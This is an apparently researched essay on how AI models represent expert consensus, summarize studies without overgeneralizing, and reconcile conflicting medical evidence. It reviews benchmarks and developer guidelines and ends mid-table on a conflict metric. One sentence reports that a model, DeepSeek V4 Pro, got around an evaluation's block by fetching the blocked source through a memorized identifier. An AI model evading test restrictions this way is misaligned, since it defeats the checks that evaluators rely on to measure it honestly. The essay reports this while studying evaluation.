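In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of several news articles. Those who read claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. This belief appeared to account for much of the lost certainty.

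Giving the numbers may not prevent this. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed participants how many experts had taken each position on various economic questions. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between questions with high and low agreement, even though they had seen the same counts. A model that writes "95% of specialists accept this" and then gives each side a paragraph of equal length may therefore still mislead its reader.

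The space an answer gives to each position matters as well as the share of experts it reports for that position. On a settled question, the answer can usually leave the dissenters out. If the user asks about them, it should describe their view accurately, state how few experts hold it, and explain why other specialists reject it. Equal space is defensible when a question is contested and nobody knows the shares, provided the answer includes that fact.

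### Whether the detail confuses readers

Developers may object that ordinary readers don't want shares, ranges and rival definitions, and will trust an answer less if it contains them. The evidence partly supports this. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that presenting uncertainty as disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects, such as making the science seem less credible. Presenting it as error ranges or probabilities had positive effects or none.

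*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for ranges. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of that decrease. "Between 2% and 4%" is therefore probably better than "about 3%, although there is some uncertainty".

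None of this justifies hiding a real dispute. If experts do disagree, a reader who becomes less confident after learning this understands the situation better. Lower trust would be a problem only if the answer exaggerated the disagreement. The objection is more convincing about length. A reader may stop after two sentences, so the opening has to be accurate by itself. Details such as the correction for unreliable measurement can come later, or wait until the user asks.

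### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these documents directly affect the models' answers. Anthropic uses its constitution at various stages of training, including when its model Claude writes training conversations and ranks possible responses. If a phrase about balance is ambiguous, the model's own interpretation of it can therefore end up in the training data.

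In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. OpenAI takes this value to mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model's own uncertainty is different from disagreement among experts, since a model can be quite certain that economists disagree, or unsure about something they settled long ago.

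Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the revised Spec lets the model take a side when a user asks it to, but otherwise tells it to approach questions objectively. A model that takes a side on a contested conclusion should label the judgment as its own and still describe the experts' positions. Otherwise the user could mistake the model's preference for the state of expert opinion.

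The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gave more detailed guidance on this point. OpenAI told its models that, on factual questions, they should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where there were several perspectives, they should present the strongest arguments for each and give attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". They should also avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view existed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the older guidance probably still reflects what OpenAI wants, even though the wording has changed.

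Proportionate attention is a good rule, and it fits Koehler's results. But OpenAI did not specify whose acceptance counts. The 10,000-hour rule, for example, is widely accepted by the public, but few researchers accept it. Acceptance can also differ from the evidence, as when a new trial discredits a treatment that most doctors still use.

The examples in that part of the 2025 document did not help much because they covered subjects such as dog adoption, affirmative action and taxes on the wealthy. In the approved answer on taxes, proponents mention revenue and fairness while opponents warn of lower investment. Fairness is a matter of values, but the effect on investment is an empirical question that economists study. The answer gives neither the size of the effect nor the share of economists who expect it, so it treats an empirical disagreement as if it were a difference in values. Mowshowitz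 makes a related complaint that many of the new examples in the 2026 revision have obvious answers and teach the model little about difficult cases.

In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This matters because people often build the popular version of a finding into their questions. For example, a model asked "How can I fit 10,000 hours of practice into five years?" should correct the premise before giving any advice about scheduling.

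Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes balanced perspectives on controversial topics a default. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn this default off, for instance to provide one-sided material for debate practice. Anthropic also explicitly rules out false balance and wants Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. This is close to the distinction between settled and contested claims, although Claude still has to judge which claims are settled.

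In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This wording covers contested conclusions reasonably well, but it doesn't specify which information is reliable, so an agency and a supplier could disagree about whether an answer about a divided field complies.

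Political neutrality is also easier to measure than fidelity to experts, and companies may concentrate on it for that reason. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts "asymmetric coverage" as a form of bias where several legitimate viewpoints exist. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness in Anthropic's own evaluation, against 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced these, but such scores still concern political arguments, where equal treatment is often appropriate. A model could score well and still give both sides of a settled scientific question the same space.

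Instructions can switch off the default. OpenAI's 2025 rule on objectivity let developers and users customize it, and Anthropic lets operators do so. Anyone testing a model should therefore record every instruction it received, because a one-sided answer may be what someone asked for.

### Two answers to the practice question

Suppose a user asks, "Does it take 10,000 hours of practice to become an expert?" A short answer can say that there is no fixed number of hours, that practice improves performance, and that researchers disagree about how much of the difference between people it explains. It can leave out the percentages, because giving only one would favour one side of the dispute and giving several would require explanation.

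> No, there is no fixed number of hours. The figure comes from a 1993 study in which the best violin students at one academy had averaged over 10,000 hours of practice by age 20. Becoming an expert takes extensive training, but psychologists disagree about how much of the difference in skill between people is due to practice.

A longer answer can name the two camps and explain why their numbers differ. It should still open with the same correction, because some readers will stop there, and keep the warning that the percentages describe differences between people.

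> No, there is no fixed number of hours, although researchers agree that becoming an expert takes extensive training. The 10,000-hour figure comes from a 1993 study of 30 violin students in West Berlin by Anders Ericsson and colleagues. The best group had averaged over 10,000 hours of practice alone by age 20, by their own recollection. Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* turned this average into a rule in 2008, and Ericsson objected. When other researchers repeated the study in 2019, the totals for good players at age 18 ranged from about 3,000 to 21,000 hours. Psychologists disagree about how much practice explains why some people perform better than others. Brooke Macnamara and colleagues combined 88 studies and found that practice explained about 14% of the variation, from 1% in professions to 24% in games. Ericsson and Harwell kept only the results that met their stricter criteria for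 practice and performance, and got 29%, or 61% after correcting for unreliable measurement. The 14% is uncorrected, so it is fairer to compare it with the 29%. It is not known how many researchers hold each view. These percentages describe differences between people, not how much you would improve by practising, which could be a great deal.

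## Checking whether a summary keeps a study's scope and certainty

A model given the violin paper can still leave out the paper's limits when summarizing it. This error is easier to test for than most because the tester needs only the study and the model's summary.

### The comparison, step by step

The tester lists the claims about results in both the source and the summary, leaving out background and methods. The tester then pairs each summary claim with the source claim it restates and compares the two on population, tense, quantity, causal strength, certainty and advice.

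The example below comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, summarized the abstract of a study comparing the drugs aspirin and enoxaparin for preventing blood clots after surgery.

| Feature | Abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis | Patients having a hip or knee replaced |
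| Tense | Aspirin "resulted in" more clots | Enoxaparin "is more effective" |
| Quantity | Clots within 90 days | No time limit |
| Causal strength | The choice of drug affected the clot rate | The same |
| Certainty | Stated outright | "The study suggests" |
| Advice | None | None |

The summary is broader than the study in population, tense and quantity, but it expresses less certainty. A single pass-or-fail verdict would not show this difference, so the tester should score each feature separately.

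Causal strength needs a separate check. Another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which presents a correlation as causation. Peters and Chin-Yee had no category for causal strength, so they listed this example as a change of tense.

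Finally, people should check a sample without knowing who or what wrote each text. The sample should include claims that passed, since checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what the test missed. Peters and Chin-Yee had two people code the texts and a third, who did not know where the summaries came from, code 100 of them. The coders' agreement, corrected for chance, was high (between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect), probably because tense and missing numbers are easy to spot.

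### What the 2025 test found

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summarized 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three kinds of broadening:

- A claim about a specific or counted group becomes a *generic*, an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
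- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense one.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

A text counted as "generalized" if any claim it made about results was generic, in the present tense or a recommendation. By this standard, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were already generalized. The table shows how many of the models' summaries were generalized under each of three prompts. The first prompt only asked for a summary. The step-by-step prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

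| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

The accuracy prompt made summaries worse for every model here except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of something and then think of it more, but they did not test this. Length is another possible reason. If the prompt produced longer summaries, each had more room for at least one broad claim, and the analysis did not adjust for length. The result covers only one wording of the instruction and models from 2025 or earlier, so it does not show that asking for accuracy generally makes summaries worse.

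The other four models received only the simple prompt for these abstracts. The share of generalized summaries was 19% for Claude 2, 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 41% for ChatGPT-4.5 and 51% for LLaMA 2. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, and that Claude stayed closest to the sources because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. The Claude result deserves some caution, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share was twice that of the abstracts and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper lists ChatGPT-4.5, with almost the same share, among the models that did differ, although its p-value of 0.047 does not meet the paper's stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis.

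The general science abstracts contributed little to these results. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 were generalized, including 20 of the 100 medical ones, so 88 of the 100 from general science journals must have been. A yes-or-no measure can hardly detect further broadening in a text that already counts as broad. With GPT-4 Turbo, the generalized share rose only from 88% of the general science abstracts to 91% of their summaries, compared with a rise from 20% to 50% for the medical ones. The test would be more informative with sources whose conclusions are restricted, or if claims were compared one by one.

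The error rate also depends on the choice of denominator. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o added a broad conclusion when summarizing 48 medical abstracts that had none and dropped the broad conclusion from 3 that had one, a net rise of 45. Only 80 abstracts had no broad conclusion to begin with, so the model added one in 60% of the cases where it could have.

### Why "five times more likely" is wrong

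For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarize new studies for other clinicians. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized the findings. The odds of generalizing were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

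An odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. ChatGPT-4o's row in the table above shows the difference:

| | Generalized | Not generalized | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 20 | 80 | 20/80 = 0.25 |
| ChatGPT-4o summaries | 65 | 35 | 65/35 = 1.86 |

The summaries were 3.25 times as likely as the abstracts to be generalized (65% versus 20%), but the odds ratio is 1.86 divided by 0.25, or about 7.4. The two ratios are close when an event is rare and differ more as it becomes common. The difference is larger for LLaMA 3.3, whose odds ratio in the full statistical analysis was 39. The paper describes its summaries as 39 times more likely to contain generalized conclusions, but 20% of the abstracts already had such conclusions, so no model's summaries could be more than five times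 as likely to contain them.

An odds ratio of 4.85 can correspond to different ratios of probabilities, depending on how often the experts' summaries were generalized. If half of them had been, the experts' odds would be 1 and the models' odds 4.85, so 83% of the models' summaries would have been generalized, about 1.7 times the experts' share. If 5% of the experts' summaries had been generalized, the models' share would be about 20%, or four times as high.

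The odds ratio of 4.85 also pools very different results. Compared with the experts' summaries, it was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Half of the 600 summaries came from ChatGPT-4, which the researchers tested three times.

Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were "five times more likely" than human experts to oversimplify findings, but Llama was not part of the comparison with experts. The misreading starts in the study's abstract, which uses nearly the same words. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure is for Llama 3.3 with the accuracy prompt, and it measures broader wording, not inaccuracy.

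The same caution applies to *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. If half the summaries were generalized at 0.7, about 19% would be generalized at 0. That is still a large improvement, but only 400 of the summaries used a temperature of 0, and many chat websites don't let users change the temperature.

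### Newer models

All ten of those models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the test directly on the models of 2026. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch tried the three prompts on the researchers' own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of broadening did not reliably appear. Grawitch rightly calls this anecdotal.

The best recent evidence comes from a related test. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined systems that search for many documents and write a report with citations. They use *smoothing* for conclusions that are stronger or broader than the cited documents support. Their software extracts a report's main conclusions and then searches the cited documents twice, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts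 it. It groups the evidence by topic, and a language model rates each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A rating of 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially misleading, and 4 or more means severe smoothing. These are the results on the largest of the four sets of questions:

| System | Rated 3 or more | Rated 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
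| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

QUEST and DR Tulu are open research systems. The ranking differs from the 2025 one, in which Claude did best and ChatGPT poorly, but the tasks are too different to show whether either company's models have improved or declined. One common pattern was loss of scope, where a result from a particular set-up becomes a general conclusion. Another was language that sounded final, as when one report stated that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the evidence, it only reduces.

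The percentages are less certain than the existence of the problem. Two people independently rated 73 of the conclusions. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 96% of the time. One of them gave a 3 or more to 62% of the conclusions that the software rated 3 or more. Gemini's lead over the other systems in smoothing is too large for these disagreements to explain, but the gap between Opus 5.5 and QUEST could easily be noise.

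Singha Roy and colleagues also tested remedies. Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 had opened only 2%, so both relied mostly on search excerpts. The researchers gave the two systems the full documents, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that still scored 3 or more.

| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
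|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions helped here, unlike the 2025 accuracy prompt. The reason could be that the models are newer, or that an instruction about the strength of claims is more specific than a ban on inaccuracies. The instructions also worked much better when the model had the text that contained the limits.

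In the past year, tests of language models on medical research found similar errors. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested three models on summaries of clinical trials. The worst problem was claims that the researchers couldn't trace to the trial record, and the summaries also tended to present results favourably. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT and Gemini models drafted updates to a cancer guideline, and both often called modest effects "practice-changing". In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 was asked whether a shoulder operation helps people with muscular dystrophy. It noted that no randomized trials existed but still answered "yes" rather than "no evidence", so a test that checked only for the caveat would have missed the error.

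Some comparisons go against the models, but *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* found no significant difference. It compared 300-word summaries of a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation written by human experts with ones by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. The researchers generated each summary only once, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. A consensus statement also consists largely of general recommendations, so a summary of one is probably less likely to overstate its scope than a summary of a single trial.

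### How people and models read unquantified claims

Whether a generic misleads depends on how people read it. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" could refer to some patients, most patients or all of them. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. They also gave the conclusions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in 50 separate runs each. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was. The table shows how other raters' scores for the generics differed from laypeople's, in points on the scale.

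| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Specialists read the claims more narrowly than laypeople did, and the models rated them as applying more broadly than either group did. A researcher who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" for colleagues may therefore expect them to infer limits that a lay reader won't, and a model that repeats the sentence to lay readers leaves them without those limits.

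A common remedy is to report results in the past tense, as Peters and Chin-Yee recommended in 2025. The new study weakens the case for this, because the past tense lowered specialists' ratings of how widely a claim applied much more than it lowered laypeople's. "Statins reduced cardiovascular events" may be faithful to the source and still not tell a lay reader that the result came from a particular group, so naming the group is probably safer.

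The researchers also asked people and language models which wording best reports a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the version without "suggests" in 52% of its runs, while DeepSeek usually chose the version with it.

These ratings do not establish why models produce so many generics, because rating a sentence is a different task from writing a summary. The models' higher ratings are also not always mistakes. Peters and colleagues note that DeepSeek often cited other research in support of a rating, and a large literature supports some of the 18 conclusions, including the one about statins. The study didn't measure how widely each finding applies, so it cannot show which group's ratings were most accurate.

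### Automatic measures and what they miss

Comparing every claim by hand is slow, but two kinds of software can do part of the work. One estimates whether two sentences report the same finding. In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) had people with a relevant degree rate 3,600 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence from a paper and one from a news story or tweet about it. This *information-matching score* runs from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same). The researchers added 2,400 pairs that software had labelled as obvious matches or mismatches, and trained language models to predict the score.

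This works better than measuring how similar the wording is. In one pair, both sentences were about the sweetener erythritol and weight gain around the waist, and they scored 0.88 out of 1 on a standard similarity measure. But raters gave the pair a 1 for information, because one sentence reported a link between the sweetener and the weight gain while the other only commented on how consistent the results were. Another pair scored only 0.38 for similarity but 4.4 for information, because the news sentence added detail to the same finding.

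The score is therefore useful for pairing the claims in a summary with those in the source, but much less useful for detecting a change of scope, because it doesn't indicate which sentence is broader. The two sentences about enoxaparin would probably score highly, since both report that the same treatment did better in the same comparison. A high score also doesn't mean that either sentence is true. As Wright and colleagues point out, two sentences can describe the same information equally badly. Small differences in the score mean little, because agreement between the raters was only 0.52 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

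The other kind of software measures how certain a sentence sounds. Pei and Jurgens developed one example in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021). It rates each finding's overall certainty and identifies which aspects are certain or uncertain, such as a number or the framing of the result. A tester can run it on both sentences in a pair to see whether the summary sounds more confident than the source.

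This measure has the opposite weakness. It would probably rate the enoxaparin summary as more cautious than the abstract because the summary contains "suggests", and it would miss the omission of the population and time limit. It also measures how confident the wording is, not how strong the evidence is, so a summary that copies the tone of an abstract that states a weak finding boldly gets a perfect match. Using either score as a training reward would reward the model for exploiting these gaps, so both need the separate checks of population, quantity and causal strength.

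### When a broader statement is justified

Grawitch objects that much of what Peters and Chin-Yee count as error is ordinary inference. Readers want a summary to explain what a result means, and researchers themselves generalize freely in their discussion sections. On this view, abstracts are the most cautious part of a paper, so almost any summary will look exaggerated compared with them.

A summary that matches a paper's abstract may be too confident for the paper as a whole. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions. In six of the eight journals, the discussion made the weakest claim. However, the ratings come from a single model, and all eight journals belong to one publisher. A discussion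 can also state its main result cautiously while speculating about other things.

Abstracts can also overstate a study's scope. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in research evaluating AI models make claims about AI in general, although the studies tested particular models. Before using an abstract as a reference, a tester can check it against the full paper. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes software that finds the evidence in a paper for each claim in its abstract or introduction and scores how far the claim's wording goes beyond that evidence.

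Grawitch is right about the other point, though. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the broader claims were warranted, and they agree that generalizing is a normal part of science and can help readers.

If a model attributes a claim to a study, the tester should compare the claim with that study. If the model makes a broader claim, it should present it as its own inference or as the conclusion of other research, and the tester should compare it with a record for the field, such as a systematic review. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in men over 60, and a review of many trials found the same in adults generally. A model could write, "In this trial the drug lowered blood pressure in men over 60. Other trials have found similar effects in women and younger adults." This tells the reader that the drug probably works more widely, without attributing the broader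 finding to the trial.

Without the second record, the model should keep the study's limits. Peters and Chin-Yee give the example of a trial in which dulaglutide, at one of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. Its summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, all of which a doctor would need.

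The tester should also count summaries that are narrower or less certain than the source. A model could pass a test for overgeneralization by putting every result in the past tense and adding "might", even where the source states a well-supported general conclusion. One participant in the study of generics complained that a "might" sentence "avoids stating anything at all". Overcautious summaries were rare in the 2025 test, at most 7 in 100 for the newer models, but they could become common in a model trained only to avoid broad claims.

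## Checking how a model handles studies that conflict

A model given several documents can report each one accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from them as a whole. A tester therefore needs to know why the documents disagree, what a careful reviewer would conclude from them, and whether they are the right documents to consult.

### Why the documents disagree

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected 458 questions along with web pages that Google returned for them, about nine per question. Annotators sorted the questions by how the pages related to each other. Each category calls for a different response:

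| Relation between the pages | Example | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement and summarize each side neutrally |
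| Outdated information | How many countries recognize same-sex marriage? | Use the most recent figure |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? (One page gives the date of the finale.) | Ignore the wrong page |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning mode on, gave the fitting response to only 36% of the questions in the third category. Models typically gave one side or leaned heavily toward it. Gemini's share of fitting responses rose to 73% when it first had to predict the category, and to 88% when the researchers supplied the correct one. The model could evidently write this kind of response but often failed to identify the questions that needed it. Predicting the category slightly reduced the share of fitting responses to questions without any conflict, from 78% to 75%. Newer models have replaced this one, but developers can easily try the prediction step on them.

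The third category is too broad for scientific questions. It includes both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?", so both would get a neutral summary. That suits the first question, but for the second a reviewer would ask whether some trials are larger or better, and whether pooling them resolves the disagreement. A neutral summary of one large, careful trial and one small, flawed one would wrongly present them as equally strong evidence.

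### Giving models the reviewers' own studies

Cochrane's reviewers have already weighed conflicting studies on many medical questions, so a tester can give a model the same studies and compare its conclusions with theirs. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues built a test called MedEvidence from 100 Cochrane reviews and ran it on 24 models (*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, 2025).

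One of the reviews shows what the models have to reproduce. Two trials of the cholera vaccine Shanchol found that it cut cases by 76% and by 45% over two years. As risk ratios, the risk with the vaccine divided by the risk without it, these are 0.24 and 0.55. The reviewers averaged the logarithms of the ratios, giving the trials weights of 50.8% and 49.2%:

0.508 × (−1.43) + 0.492 × (−0.60) ≈ −1.02, and e^(−1.02) ≈ 0.36

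The pooled estimate is therefore a 64% reduction. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.16 to 0.81, is wider than either trial's interval because the two results differ so much. A model that called the evidence on this vaccine "mixed" would be wrong, since both trials showed a clear benefit and differed only in its size.

MedEvidence has 284 questions of the form "Is this outcome higher, lower, or the same when comparing this treatment to that one?" There are five permitted answers:

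| Answer | When it is correct |
|---|---|
| Higher, or lower | The reviewers reported a difference, even a hedged one |
| No difference | The reviewers found no difference, or no significant one |
| Uncertain effect | The reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion |
| Insufficient data | No study contained enough data to analyse |

"Reduces" and "may reduce" both count as "lower", so the test does not show whether a model keeps the reviewers' hedges.

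The best model, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4% of the questions right, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. Every model got the same 53 questions wrong. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently do better, and extra training on medical text usually lowered accuracy. Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they often confused with "no difference". These two answers mean very different things for a patient, because "no difference" implies evidence that the treatments work about equally well, while "uncertain effect" leaves open that one is much better.

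Every model wrongly answered a question about pupils and staff who had been in contact with a COVID-19 case at school. A trial compared daily testing with ten days of isolation. The Cochrane reviewers judged the effect on infections uncertain, because many staff test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and cited a rate ratio of 0.96, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22, which is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more. The ratio also covered only infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

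The opposite error also occurred, with two studies of surgical drains that seemed to disagree about whether the drains prevent fluid-filled cysts. The reviewers pooled the studies and found no significant difference, but DeepSeek V3 noted the conflict and answered "uncertain effect". Training a model to express more doubt would help with the school question but not with this one.

Accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence, which the reviewers had rated using GRADE, and with agreement among the studies. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism toward weak studies. The school example supports this, but the gap between 92% and 41% is weaker evidence than it seems because of how the researchers measured agreement. They had DeepSeek V3 answer each question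 from one study at a time, and counted a study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the review's. When a question had only one study, counting that study as disagreeing therefore meant little more than that DeepSeek V3 had answered the question wrong.

The researchers also tried a prompt that asked the model to act as a Cochrane reviewer, summarize each study's design and population, and grade its evidence before answering. This helped the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%, and models still did worse on weaker evidence. The prompt also made models answer from their own summaries instead of the articles, so the drop may reflect details the summaries left out.

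*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested scepticism more crudely. Models were given the abstracts behind 81 meta-analyses, and a panel of language models scored their conclusions from 0 to 5. The best average was 3.17. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in every abstract, all the models wrote coherent but false conclusions and scored about 1. This is weaker evidence of a flaw than the scores suggest, because the reversed abstracts did not contradict each other. A model could have noticed the problem only from background knowledge, and many developers want their models to follow the documents supplied.

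### Results from 2026

MedEvidence and MedMeta both tested models that are now out of date. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on newer ones. Their task is harder because the model must find the studies on the web as well as reconcile them. They compared each model's conclusions with those of 268 Cochrane reviews published too recently to be in the main models' training data.

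Software splits the model's answer and the reviewers' conclusion into single facts, then computes precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the model's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. If a model states ten facts, of which the review supports six and contradicts one, its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. *Recall* is the share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the model's answer covers. The final score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high.

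A model with web access could find the review and copy it, so the researchers also ran the test with the review blocked. They had to keep improving the block. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, got around it by using a review's identifier it had memorized to fetch the text from a database.

| System | F1, review available | F1, review blocked |
|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | 0.427 | 0.315 |
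| GPT-5.1 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.213 | 0.194 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, a later OpenAI model, reached 0.411 with the review blocked. This is progress, but it does not mean that 41% of the model's statements were correct, because the score also falls when a true statement does not appear in the review or a correct answer is incomplete.

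Contradictions are more worrying. Depending on the system and setting, 45% to 84% of the conclusions in the main test contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Some of these are probably false alarms, because one wrong label is enough to flag a whole conclusion, and two doctors who checked facts for correctness agreed on the label for only 69% of them. The researchers also read 20 logs closely and found failures of synthesis in 18, such as overstating evidence that the reviewers called very uncertain, but problems with finding or choosing sources in only 6.

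Tools that people already use have the same problem. When the reviews were available, 56% of the conclusions from Google's AI Overview contained a contradiction, as did 51% of those from OpenEvidence, a service for doctors.

### Measuring conflict without an expert conclusion

Most questions have no Cochrane review. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a measure that needs only the model's answer and the documents behind it. A language model splits the answer into claims and labels each document as supporting a claim (+), contradicting it (−) or irrelevant to it (0). There are two versions of the score, and lower is better for both:

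CS-C = claims with at least one + and at least one − / all claims

CS-R = the average, over all claims, of (number of −) / (number of + and −)

Suppose a model answers the question about 10,000 hours of practice using a news story, a blog post, Ericsson and Harwell's article and the 2014 meta-analysis:

| Claim in the answer | News story | Blog post | Ericsson and Harwell | Meta-analysis | Ratio |
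|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise takes 10,000 hours | + | + | − | 0 | 1/3 |
| The figure comes from a study of violinists | + | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Practice explains most of the difference in skill | 0 | + | + | − | 1/3 |
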